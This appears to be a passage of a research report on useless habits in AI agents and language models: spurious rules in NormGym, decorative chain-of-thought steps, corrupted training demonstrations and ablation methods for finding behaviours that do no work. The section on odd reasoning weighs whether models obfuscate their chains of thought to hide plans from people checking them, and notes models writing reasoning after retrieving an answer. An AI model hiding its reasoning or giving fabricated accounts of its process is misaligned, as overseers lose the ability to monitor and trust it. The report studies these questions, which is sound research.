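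The classifier received only the last 20 turns of each run and gave one reason per failure, so it could have missed earlier loops. The analysis also left out the smaller student, whose performance the unfiltered data hurt more. The experiment therefore shows that repetitive recordings can make an agent less successful, but not that the agent copies the repetition. To show that, researchers would have to count loops in the complete runs of both versions, as Chen and colleagues did.

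### Learning a hidden rule from other agents

Agents may also acquire useless behavior by watching others. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places language models in a simulated community with a hidden rule, on a grid that represents a public place such as a café. The model controls a newcomer who has to reach one goal, such as the counter or a seat, and then leave. Simple planning programs control the other agents.

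Each test has one of 50 arbitrary rules. One rule forbids leaving by the bottom door, and another allows movement only on even-numbered turns. Others require people to queue in a zigzag or assign seats by shirt color. The rules have no practical purpose in the simulation, although such rules may have social uses, discussed in a later section. An agent that breaks a rule gets a red X for one turn, and the newcomer also loses points if it breaks one.

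The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. After each step, it can revise a written statement of what it thinks the rule is. The researchers then keep the final statement unchanged and run new episodes, some in the café and some in an unfamiliar place. They design every episode so that the shortest route breaks the rule. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes both goals without breaking the rule.

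| Newcomer | Success in the café |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Four smaller open models | 0 to 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% |

In unfamiliar places, Opus 5 still succeeded in 51.3 percent of episodes. Most of the difficulty was in discovering the rule, since GPT-5.6 Sol did very well once it had the rule. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these scores don't measure what the best current models can do.

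Li and colleagues base the human figure of 88 percent on only the best result for each rule, so a typical person may well have scored lower. Fifty people each tried two rules from a random selection of 25, which gives about four people per rule. The study included people mainly to check that the tests were solvable.

The models' stated beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe it had to keep its distance from agents of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this imagined rule without penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up the belief only when one of its own moves drew a penalty.

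The prompt's design may explain part of this pattern. The newcomer's memory held its last ten steps and up to five older steps that had led to a sanction, so evidence that a move was allowed disappeared sooner than evidence that it wasn't. The prompt also highlighted the newcomer's own sanctions in words, while others' sanctions appeared only as marks in the picture. A version with equal records of both would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

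Li and colleagues also tried to teach a small model the skill. Their best training method raised its success on new rules from 0 to 13.7 percent, but the model still learned almost nothing from other agents' behavior.

### Spurious rules

Li and colleagues also examined what else the models believed. They had GPT-5.6 Sol split each final statement into separate rules and compare these with the true one. It gave each rule one of five labels:

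- correct, if it stated the essential content of the true rule
- partially correct, if it captured only part of that content
- task-generic, if it repeated something from the instructions, such as avoiding collisions
- spurious, if it added a requirement that neither the instructions nor the true rule contained
- incorrect, if it contradicted the true rule, for instance by naming the wrong door

In Opus 5's final beliefs, 43 percent of the rules were spurious and 29 percent were task-generic. In one test, Opus 5 correctly described how to queue but added that agents had to leave by a certain route and keep out of certain areas.

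The 43 percent is a share of the rules Opus 5 stated, not of the tests it took. Each test had only one hidden rule, but Opus 5 often listed four or more, so at most about 25 percent of such a list could be correct. A model that lists more rules can therefore have a higher spurious share even if it understands the hidden rule equally well, and Opus 5 had the best success rate.

The labels are also somewhat uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own beliefs as well as its competitors'. Li and colleagues checked its judgment with 30 people, who agreed or strongly agreed with about 70 percent of its ratings. But those ratings scored how accurate a whole belief was, so the check didn't cover the labels for individual rules.

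Uncertainty is probably the main reason for keeping spurious rules. The section on evolution gave the condition for responding to a doubtful signal as *pb* > *c*. Here, the newcomer loses 20 points for a violation and 0.1 for each step. If avoiding an area takes four extra steps, *b* is 20 and *c* is 0.4, so the detour is worthwhile whenever the chance that the area is forbidden exceeds 2 percent. The models' instructions included these rewards and penalties. Success also didn't depend on taking a short route, so a needless detour usually didn't lower the final score.

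Penalties can have a similar effect without any language model or demonstrations. Li and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on reward alone. One type of network completed every task in the café when violations and collisions carried no penalty, but only 10.7 percent when they did. With penalties, it waited on 55 percent of its steps and did nothing but wait in about a fifth of episodes. Waiting that much interferes with the task, but it avoids penalties.

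### Copying a useless step from the prompt

Another experiment in *NormGym* tests copying almost directly. Li and colleagues took eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had always succeeded and gave all the other agents an extra, useless habit. In some tests they all left by the same door, and in others they paused after every move. There was no penalty for ignoring the habit.

GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time with six of the eight rules, and it never mistook the habit for the hidden rule. Its performance fell with the other two, which forbade a particular door. In one of these cases, it took the pauses to mean that agents were queueing or giving way to each other.

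Li and colleagues conclude that simple imitation doesn't generally explain the model's success. However, their test doesn't show whether the model copied the other agents' habit of pausing after every move. A model that did so would usually still reach its goals without breaking the rule, so it would score 100 percent. To detect copying, the researchers would have to compare how often the model pauses when the other agents have the habit and when they don't.

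Language models can use demonstrations in a prompt, as GPT-6 Astra did with the robot operator's corrections. They can also pick up bad advice from a prompt, as in the experiment with the unlucky tool. Neither experiment included a useless step for the model to copy.

A better experiment would add unneeded actions to a known share of the demonstrations. Researchers could put ten solved Blocksworld puzzles in the prompt and, in some of them, have the hand pick up a free block from the table and put it straight back. Those plans would still work but would be two actions longer than necessary. The same model would then solve new puzzles after seeing the extra actions in 0, 2, 5, 8 or 10 of the examples.

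The condition with no planted steps provides a baseline, because models sometimes add moves by themselves. If the model copies the examples, it should make the planted move more often as a larger share of the examples contain it. With 400 new puzzles per condition, the measured rate would typically differ from a true rate of 20 percent by only about 2 percentage points. The full puzzle would stay in view, so forgetting would be an unlikely explanation for extra moves.

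The model might still include the step in case there is an unstated requirement. Researchers could test this by stating in half the prompts that the listed rules are complete and that the shortest plan is best. If the step disappeared from those plans, the model had probably included it because of uncertainty about the rules or because it seemed to be part of the expected format. Copying would be the better explanation if the step persisted.

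Researchers could also train copies of the model on the same mixtures of examples instead of putting the examples in the prompt. They could then train the copies further on reward, with and without a small penalty per action, to test whether the habit survives as the earlier calculations predict.

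## Reasoning steps that do not affect the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can test a step by changing it and checking whether the answer changes. In several open models, roughly 30 to 60 percent of the steps in solutions to math problems have almost no measurable effect on the answer. Imitation and reward training can both produce such steps, but for different reasons.

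### Treating reasoning as a sequence of actions

A language model writes its reasoning, or chain of thought, one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats a reasoning model as a policy whose actions can be tokens, proof steps or tool calls. A sentence of reasoning is an action that changes only the model's own input, so it can affect the answer only by changing what the model writes afterwards.

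A researcher can easily test whether a reasoning step affects the answer by stopping the model after that step, changing a number in it and asking for the answer, while keeping the question and the network the same. A decorative step has little or no causal effect on the answer.

A step can also affect the answer without improving it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tested models that write reasoning before choosing an action. Altering the reasoning lowered a score from 72.14 to 11.84 percent, so the text influenced the choice. But writing reasoning first helped only the weaker models and made the stronger ones perform worse.

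### The True-Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measure the effect of each sentence in a chain of thought. They change the numbers in the sentence by one to three, or delete the sentence if it has no numbers. They then add the words "The final result is" and record how much probability the model gives to the answer it reached with its full, unaltered reasoning.

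They make this comparison twice. With the earlier steps intact, it tests whether the step is necessary. With the numbers in the earlier steps altered as well, it tests whether the step can lead the model to the answer largely by itself. If *N* and *S* are the changes in probability in these two tests, the True-Thinking Score is

TTS = ½ (|*N*| + |*S*|)

Suppose a model calculates that 12 × 15 = 180 and then checks the result another way. When the first calculation is intact, the probability of answering 180 is 0.98 with a correct check and 0.96 with an altered one, so *N* is 0.02. When the first calculation is altered, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.10, so *S* is 0.40. The score is the average of the two, 0.21. The check serves as a backup, which the first test alone would largely miss because it leaves the first calculation intact.

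The study covered eleven open models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. Most of the problems came from four mathematics collections, from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition problems (MATH, AMC and AIME). Outsiders can't easily run such tests on the leading closed models because, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* notes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning.

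Zhao and colleagues counted a step as decorative if its score was 0.005 or less, meaning an average change of at most half a percentage point. On MATH, nearly 60 percent of steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 percent in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Decorative and influential steps were mixed together, though later steps tended to have higher scores. In a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, only 6.4 percent of steps scored above 0.3.

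Even steps that check earlier work can fail to affect the answer. In one example, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression and then verified the result. Altering the numbers in the verification changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion.

These shares may overstate how much of the reasoning is useless, because the model has to answer immediately after the step being tested. Suppose a solution begins by letting *x* be the side of a square. The model may be unable to answer at that point with or without the sentence, so the score would be close to zero even if every later calculation uses *x*. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal paths and is designed mainly for mathematics. They describe the score as a probe that finds representative examples, which is a weaker claim than saying it fully explains the model's reasoning.

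A model might also recognize an altered number as a mistake and continue with the right one. A check that changes nothing on most problems could still be useful if it occasionally catches an error. Altering earlier steps only partly tests for this possibility.

### Removing steps and switching them on

If low-scoring steps are unnecessary, removing them should have little effect on accuracy. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's solutions and had the model answer from the rest. It kept most of its accuracy, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead. The model therefore didn't need to reread the low-scoring steps, though it may still have needed to write them in order to produce the remaining ones.

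They next tested this more directly by training Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 solutions to MATH problems with half the steps removed, then giving it new problems to solve from scratch. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88 percent, while the average length of its solutions fell by one third, from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper gives the reduction as 66 percent, which appears to be the share that remained.

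On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76 to 87 percent and solution length fell from 349 to 279 tokens, so the training probably changed something besides the number of idle steps. Still, the shorter solutions fit the earlier calculation that a habit weakens when the policy clones new demonstrations that lack it.

Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* found that models often keep writing after they have effectively settled on an answer. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, detected the answer early, and stopping at that point saved up to 68 percent of tokens with little loss of accuracy. How often this happened depended on the difficulty of the task.

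Zhao and colleagues also found a direction in a model's internal activity that influences whether the model uses a step. They computed it by averaging the activity over steps with scores of at least 0.9 and subtracting the average over steps with a score of zero. They then added this direction while the model processed a step with wrong numbers that it had so far ignored. If the direction makes the model use the step, the model's answer should change from correct to wrong.

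This happened in 55 percent of cases for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AMC problems, compared with 4 percent for a random direction of the same size. Subtracting the direction from wrong steps that had misled the model corrected 56 percent of its answers, compared with 27 percent for a random direction. In a Nemotron model on AIME problems, the corresponding figures were 91 and 77 percent. The evidence that the direction can switch a step off is weaker because random directions also corrected many answers. Each figure comes from the layer where the method worked best.

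Adding the direction could also make a model use correct checks that it had previously ignored. At the best layer, this corrected about 51 percent of the wrong answers that resulted from ignoring them. A decorative step can therefore contain useful information that the model normally does not use.

### What a model learns from corrupted demonstrations

These experiments alter reasoning that a model has already written. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead altered the examples a model learned to reason from. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions written by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeated the training with damaged versions of the solutions. The training used no reward, so any differences between the resulting models came from imitation.

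| Demonstrations used for training | Average score on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits corrupted | 62.0 |
| All digits corrupted | 2.7 |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0 |
| One third of steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final explanation | 49.5 |

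(The first figure is the average of the four scores in the paper, which prints it as 56.7.)

Corrupting 70 percent of the digits in the demonstrations lowered the score by 4.3 points, and removing keywords such as "wait" and "but" lowered it by 3.3. Shuffling all the steps reduced it by 10.2 points, and deleting them reduced it by 16.8. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a demonstration matters much more than the content of each step.

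The contrast is less sharp relative to the model's gain from training. Training on correct solutions raised its score by about 12 points, and corrupting the digits removed roughly a third of that gain, about as much as shuffling one third of the steps did. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because removing 20 percent of the keywords lowered the score more than removing all of them did, and one of the tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems.

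The model may have stayed accurate despite so many wrong digits because the correct digit was still the most common one in the demonstrations. If 70 percent of digits are replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9, the correct digit still appears with probability 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37, and each wrong digit with probability 0.07. A clone that usually writes its most probable digit would therefore still calculate correctly. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, which fits the collapse to 2.7. The experiment therefore doesn't show that correct digits are unimportant when the model solves a problem.

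The keyword result is better evidence of an unnecessary feature. Kou and colleagues had traced the word "wait" mainly to imitation, and here a model trained on demonstrations without such words learned to reason nearly as well. The words may simply accompany the useful act of rechecking a step.

Models can also learn to imitate the appearance of reasoning without improving their answers. After training on solutions with 67 percent of the steps deleted, a model used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as many tokens, but its score fell slightly, from 54.2 to 53.5.

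Other experiments give conflicting results on how much the content of reasoning matters. According to Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text in a formal task without reducing performance. *Beyond Semantics* trained models from scratch on correct reasoning and found that they could still write invalid steps before correct solutions. But *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), which gave models partly completed reasoning, found that the benefit came mainly from relevant content and less from length or a general reasoning style. Content may matter more when a model has to answer from a particular text than when it learns a general method from thousands of examples.

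### Text that accompanied success

Reward training can preserve useless reasoning even if no demonstration contained it. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The model's reward depends on whether it follows a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans.

At first the model sometimes approves a Canadian applicant by chance, and training makes everything it wrote in that attempt more likely. If it happens to cite the applicant's nationality as a reason for approval, it becomes more likely to approve, so this reasoning tends to earn rewards and training strengthens it.

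Meanwhile the network may learn to make the right decision from the application without writing anything first. Once it can do this reliably, mentioning nationality no longer affects the reward. The network may still mention it because, as explained in the section on training, reward on average neither strengthens nor weakens an action that doesn't affect the reward.

In one of the essay's experiments, the trained loan model had to answer immediately, without reasoning first. It usually made the same decisions, so its reasoning had become largely unnecessary. Accuracy dropped slightly, which may have been due to the unfamiliar format. By the first section's definitions, the model's remarks about nationality are vestigial if they once guided its decisions and superstitious if they only happened to appear in successful attempts. The essay calls both kinds vestigial.

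The hidden rule also affects which remarks remain in the model's reasoning after training. Suppose the model has to approve only applicants with a negative net income. If it discusses income at the start of training, it will probably favor people with high incomes and lose reward. Training then reinforces reasoning that doesn't mention income, even though income determines the correct answer.

Commenters on the essay doubted that vestigial reasoning is common when reward depends only on the answer. One expected training to eliminate most tokens that don't help, and thought the known examples came from unfamiliar situations or from training that also scored the reasoning. Another suggested a length penalty, which the essay's author agreed would probably remove vestigial text. But the penalty would also apply to useful words, so the model might pack its reasoning into fewer, less readable words.

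The loan task is also easy enough to solve without written reasoning. When a network can't solve a problem directly, the written steps should remain useful, and reward should keep reinforcing them.

### Separating reward from imitation

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this idea on 40 kinds of puzzle. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with rewards for correct answers and measured how much its answers depended on its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token *k*, recorded the probability *p_k* of the model's final answer, and compared it with the probability *p_T* after the full text:

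CIR = average over *k* of JS(*p_k*, *p_T*)

The Causal Importance of Reasoning uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) to compare the probability of the answer before and after the reasoning. The measure is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

Reward training lowered it on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 tasks it ended below 0.1. The researchers then trained separate models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning had been unimportant and unclear, these models were as accurate or slightly more accurate, by 5 percentage points on average. On the other tasks, models that wrote reasoning were 18 points more accurate. This supports the essay's claim that useless reasoning can persist on tasks a model can do without it.

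Imitation had the opposite effect. On eight tasks where reasoning had contributed almost nothing, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini, without teaching it the final answers. They then applied the same reward training.

| Demonstrations before reward training | Causal importance at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 |
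| 64 or 512 | about 0.4 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30 percent without demonstrations to roughly 50–63 percent with larger numbers of them. The demonstrations apparently taught the model useful methods that it rarely found by itself. Adding causal importance directly to the reward also increased the reasoning's effect on the answer, without demonstrations and without reducing accuracy.

Imitation can also remove reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry answers that had no separate reasoning text. The models often stopped writing out their reasoning, even in settings where they still performed well when they did reason. The cloning loss does not depend on whether reasoning is useful, and excluding the missing reasoning from it prevented much of the collapse.

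Earlier training can also make reasoning unnecessary by teaching a model the answers. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) studied questions that overlapped with data used before reward training. In about half of these cases, the model appeared to retrieve the answer first, then write reasoning to fit it. A reward for correct answers would not distinguish this from solving the problem.

### Odd and illegible reasoning

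Some reasoning is hard to read. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, sometimes repeated words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "illusions" many times in a row. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible explanations, several of which make different predictions.

| Explanation | What the text does | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A more efficient language | Helps the model think | Removing it greatly reduces performance |
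| Spandrel, or accidental by-product | Nothing | Removing it has little or no effect |
| Context refresh | Helps the model leave an unproductive line of thought | It comes in long blocks, and removing it does some harm |
| Deliberate obfuscation | Hides reasoning from people | It is more common when people are likely to be checking |
| Natural drift | Nothing in particular | Discouraging it costs no performance |
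| Conflicting habits | Results from two learned routines interfering | It appears mainly on unusual questions |

The spandrel explanation is close to Skinner's account of superstition, since training rewards whatever accompanied a success. Meta's report on its coding model CWM, quoted in a reply to 1a3orn, gives this explanation some support. Gibberish usually declined early in reward training, but could increase later after some attempts containing it succeeded.

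Deliberate obfuscation has less support. When o3 solved science puzzles, the word "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in its reasoning as in ordinary text. In tests of its alignment, the word was 6,943 times as common. If o3 used the word to hide its plans, "marinade" should have appeared more often in the alignment tests.

Drift can't easily explain all of the language mixing either. When DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly, so some of the mixing may have been useful. Rewarding a second goal could also have interfered with learning the first.

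A model may have picked up its shorthand from human notes, even if the shorthand looks like a new private language. Late in long puzzles, DeepSeek's V3.2 model sometimes shortens "dog" to "Dg" and "fish" to "Fs". Each abbreviation takes two tokens and the full word takes one, so abbreviating saves no tokens. A length penalty may have encouraged terse writing, but these particular abbreviations look more like an imitation of how people take notes.

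The words might also matter less than the extra processing they allow, because the network does more computation with every token it writes. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots could replace readable reasoning. Changing such text might not affect the answers, even though deleting it would make them worse. The True-Thinking Score could miss this function because it usually changes only the numbers in a step. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) treats reasoning that hides information in ordinary-looking text as a separate problem from explanations invented after the answer.

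Some gibberish comes from how a model is run, not from its training. An earlier paper reported that R1's reasoning was often illegible, with an average score of 4.30 from an automated judge (higher scores mean less legible text). *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the test with a different company running the model. The average fell to about 2.3, and the share of wrong answers fell from 40 to 29 percent. The earlier paper's author largely accepted that a faulty setup had affected the results, but still thought other experiments in the paper showed models making some use of illegible text.

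The oddities in o3's reasoning may also have more than one source. A researcher who had seen the reasoning before safety training reported that word meanings had already drifted, but most of the extreme repetition appeared afterwards. That later stage included imitation training on the reasoning, so reward may not be the main cause of the repetition.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. In a passage reproduced in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, the card reports that the model used invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis during long attempts in a few reward-training tasks. It usually returned to more normal language just before it used a tool or replied to a person.

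In the sample in that passage, the model seems to plan moves in a card game. It keeps track of which cards block others, so at least part of the reasoning probably has a function. The sample also contains rows of skulls and a long scream, which may have no function. A simple way to test whether the skulls matter would be to delete them, keep the card positions, and compare the model's next moves.

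## How to detect a behavior that does no work

Engineers can test a robot's taps, or a lamp in its camera view, by removing the suspect feature, leaving everything else alone and checking whether the result changes. Deleting the skulls while keeping the card positions is the same kind of intervention. It is hard to change only the suspect feature and to run enough trials to conclude that the result stayed the same.

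The procedure has five steps.

1. Name the feature, the measure of success and the largest loss that would still be negligible. For the jar robot, a tap might be any downward fingertip movement that touches the lid before the gripper closes.
2. Remove the feature, or decide by coin toss before each trial whether to remove it. With a coin toss, gradual changes such as a warming motor affect both conditions about equally.
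3. Keep the rest the same, including the network's weights, the type of jar and the time limit.
4. Compare the success rates and state how uncertain the difference is.
5. Repeat the comparison in situations unlike the training data, because a feature that is idle in familiar kitchens may help or do harm elsewhere.

### Editing the behavior or the input

Engineers can test whether an action is irrelevant by editing the behavior, for example with a program between the policy and the motors that recognizes the start of a tap and blocks it. To test a cue, they edit the input instead, by switching the lamp on or off or painting it out of the camera image, and then let the policy act freely.

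The success rate is the main result for the taps, but for the lamp, engineers should first check whether the robot's movements change when the lamp does. If they do, the policy relies on the lamp, even if every jar still opens. The success rate then shows whether this reliance does any harm in the kitchens tested.

An edit can also change more than the engineer intended. Removing the taps, for example, also makes the arm reach the lid to grip it about a second earlier. If the success rate then falls, the cause might be the loss of contact from the taps or the loss of time, which the camera may need to focus. The engineer can distinguish these explanations by adding a third condition in which the arm hovers over the lid for as long as the taps would have taken.

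Some checks require no edit. The action-predictability test for copycat policies uses only recorded actions, but it can't establish the cause by itself.

### How many trials are enough

An engineer can use a non-inferiority test to show that removing the taps lowers performance by less than a stated margin, but no number of trials can prove that the taps have exactly zero effect.

Suppose the robot opens 90 percent of jars and a loss of less than 5 percentage points would be negligible. The engineer accepts a 5 percent risk of dismissing the taps when removing them really costs 5 points. She also wants an 80 percent chance of a clear result if removing them costs nothing. The number of trials she needs in each condition is

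*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² · 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the success rate, *d* is the margin, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5 and 80 percent. With *p* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.05, *n* is about 445, so she needs 445 jars with taps and 445 without. A margin of 10 points would require about 111 jars per condition, and a margin of 2 points about 2,780.

Twenty trials per condition are too few to show that a behavior does no work. If the robot opens 18 of 20 jars both with and without taps, removing the taps could still have lowered its true success rate by about 16 points. If removing them lowered success from 90 to 80 percent, a test with 20 trials per condition would detect the drop only about 23 percent of the time. The test will therefore probably find no significant difference whether the taps do nothing or are moderately useful. The cup-stacking robot succeeded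 in 29 of 30 trials both before and after retiming, but its true success rate may have fallen by 8 points or more.

Replaying each starting position in a simulator, with and without taps, can reduce the number of trials needed. That number then depends on how often the two runs end differently. If the outcomes differ for 6 percent of starting positions, half in each direction, about 150 pairs are enough.

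### Redundant steps in a written plan

A program can check a symbolic plan, such as a Blocksworld solution, for unnecessary steps without repeated trials. Every action has stated requirements and effects, so the program can delete a step and check whether the plan still reaches its goal. Eugene Fink and Qiang Yang defined several degrees of redundancy in 1992. Their *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* (1993) calls a plan well-justified if deleting any single action would break it, and perfectly justified if deleting any group of actions would.

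Suppose a plan for making a cup of hot water is to boil a kettle of cold water, pour the water into the cup and heat the cup in a microwave. Either the first or the third step can be removed, but not both. A program that tests each step by removing only that step from the full plan will report both as redundant, but deleting both leaves the water cold. The program therefore has to make one deletion permanent before it tests the next.

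Deleting one step at a time can also lead to the opposite mistake, judging useless steps to be necessary. Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2025), in *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning*, show this with a Blocksworld puzzle in which block B has to go on block A. The plan is to pick up C, put C on D, pick up B and put B on A. Without the first step, the hand has no block to put on D, and without the second, it is still holding C and can't pick up B. Deleting any single step breaks the plan, yet it still works if the first two are deleted together. For the same reason, a single-step check would miss the useless actions proposed earlier for the prompt experiment, picking up a free block and putting it straight back.

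Checking pairs catches both of these examples. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses such checks to generate questions for language models about whether a plan needs a given step or two consecutive steps. These checks take polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the plan's length. But they can miss larger groups of redundant steps. If a van drives from A to B, then to C and back to A without delivering anything, all three trips are redundant, but deleting only one or two of them breaks the plan.

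A 22-step plan has 231 pairs of steps but more than four million possible groups of steps. Fink and Yang report a proof that finding a perfectly justified version of a plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans* (Olz and Bercher, 2019) shows that if a plan leaves the order of some steps open, removing even one step is NP-complete when the planner may add ordering rules afterwards to repair the plan.

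Fink and Yang also describe a faster, approximate check. The program deletes one action, then keeps deleting any action that has become impossible until the remaining steps can run. If those steps still reach the goal, all the deleted actions were redundant. In the Blocksworld example, deleting the first step makes the second impossible, so the program deletes both.

Finding the best possible reduction of a plan is often practical too. Salerno and colleagues turn the task into a new planning problem in which a planner may keep or skip each original action. Their fastest version found the best reduction for 683 of 700 test plans within 30 minutes each, although many plans had hundreds of steps. A preliminary check, which they did not use in that comparison, can narrow the search further by proving that some actions are indispensable. On average, it did so for more than 85 percent of a plan's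 actions. Redundant actions made up about 4 percent of the average plan from LAMA, the planner compared with Gemini earlier, and 22.75 percent from YAHSP3, another fast planner.

A perfectly justified plan can still be longer than necessary, because these methods only delete steps. A plan that goes from London to Leeds via Bristol needs both legs, even though a direct road would be shorter. Some of Gemini's extra Blocksworld moves may likewise be necessary to its plan but avoidable with a different one.

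### Deleting a step from a policy

An engineer can't just delete a step from a policy, because a policy isn't a list of steps. If she blocks a tap and the camera image stays the same, the robot may keep trying to tap and never grip the lid.

*Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies* (Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati, 2023) tests whether a symbolic policy needs an action by tracking two versions of the situation. In the first, the action has its normal effects, and the policy uses this version to choose what to do next. In the second, the action has no effect, but the requirements of every later action must still be met. If no route to the goal works under these conditions, the action is required.

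Engineers could adapt this to the jar robot in a simulator by showing it camera images of a tapped lid while leaving the simulated lid untapped. The robot would then see what it normally sees, so any change in its success rate would come from the lid not having been tapped.

Under this strict definition, an action is required only if every successful route needs it. An action that isn't required may still be useful, because some routes may need it. Some successful policies have no required actions.

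An action can also look pointless and still be required. Sreedharan and colleagues imagine a planner that tells a commuter to order a dozen donuts before driving to work. Ordering the donuts is required if each possible outcome provides something that later steps need, but the commuter may not see this from the next few steps alone.

### Varying the starting situation

De Haan and colleagues identified misleading inputs by running their clones or asking the demonstrator for more answers. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that requires neither, provided that engineers can choose how each demonstration begins. For the jar robot, the engineers would put the jar and the arm in random positions before every recording.

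For each input, the method looks for a part of the starting situation that is statistically related to both the input's first value and the demonstrator's actions over the next few steps. The jar's position affects both the camera image and where the demonstrator reaches, so the method keeps the part of the image that shows the jar. The colleague's lamp is unrelated to the random placement, so the method hides it before training the clone.

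The random placement is important. If the demonstrator had usually put jars further to the left in the mornings, when her colleague was more often at his bench, the lamp would have been correlated with the jar's position, and the method might have kept it.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with unlimited recordings, the method almost surely never hides an input that the demonstrator uses. The random starts must cover every possible starting state, and the probabilities must meet a technical condition. The demonstrator must follow the same rule throughout, respond within a set number of steps and use only inputs that reflect the physical state of the task. If every recording began with the jar and the arm in exactly the same positions, the method would find no relationships and hide every input.

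Even with the guarantee, the method may keep some useless inputs. A jar's shadow moves with the jar, so the method would keep the shadow even if the demonstrator never looked at it. With few recordings, the method can also remove an input that has a weak but real influence.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a two-jointed arm to a target. A colored mark in each image showed the expert's previous action. In both tasks, clones trained with this method did much better than ordinary clones. On the pole task, they did nearly as well as clones trained with the mark covered by hand. On the arm task, they still did worse than those clones, probably because the network that compressed the images had not fully separated the mark from useful information. The method also can't help if the demonstrator responded to something the clone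 never observes, such as a car horn that the cameras didn't record.

### Blurring parts of the image

Pfrommer and colleagues' method examines the demonstrator's choices, so engineers need other methods to find out what a trained policy relies on. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blur random patches of the camera images and measure how far the predicted movement shifts. They attribute each shift to the blurred patches and average over 100 random selections to score each patch. They calculate what share of the most influential patches lies on irrelevant parts of the scene, such as a wall, a reflection or an unrelated object.

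π0.5 was tested on 41 simulated tasks with five random seeds. The success rate tended to be lower when a larger share of the most influential image patches was irrelevant to the task. The correlation was −0.77, the strongest result from five ways of choosing those patches. It doesn't show that relying on the background caused the failures, because the tasks ranged from ones used in training to entirely new ones, and an unfamiliar task might both lower success and make the background more influential.

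The scores seemed to reflect influence better than attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on each part of its input. When Zhang and colleagues altered irrelevant parts of the scene in three ways, changes in the scores correlated with changes in the predicted movement at 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for changes in attention weights.

The method can mislead when two different movements are equally good. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, blurring a patch might switch it from left to right, which would look like a large effect even though the task succeeds either way. Someone also has to mark which regions are irrelevant, and mistakes in that labeling carry over into the results. The method may also miss a cue such as the camera angle, which no single patch contains.

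Zhang and colleagues calculated the scores on recorded episodes, one prediction at a time, so a high score does not show that a patch affects success. Scoring one moment takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary prediction, so the method is too slow to check a robot while it works.

### Activation patching

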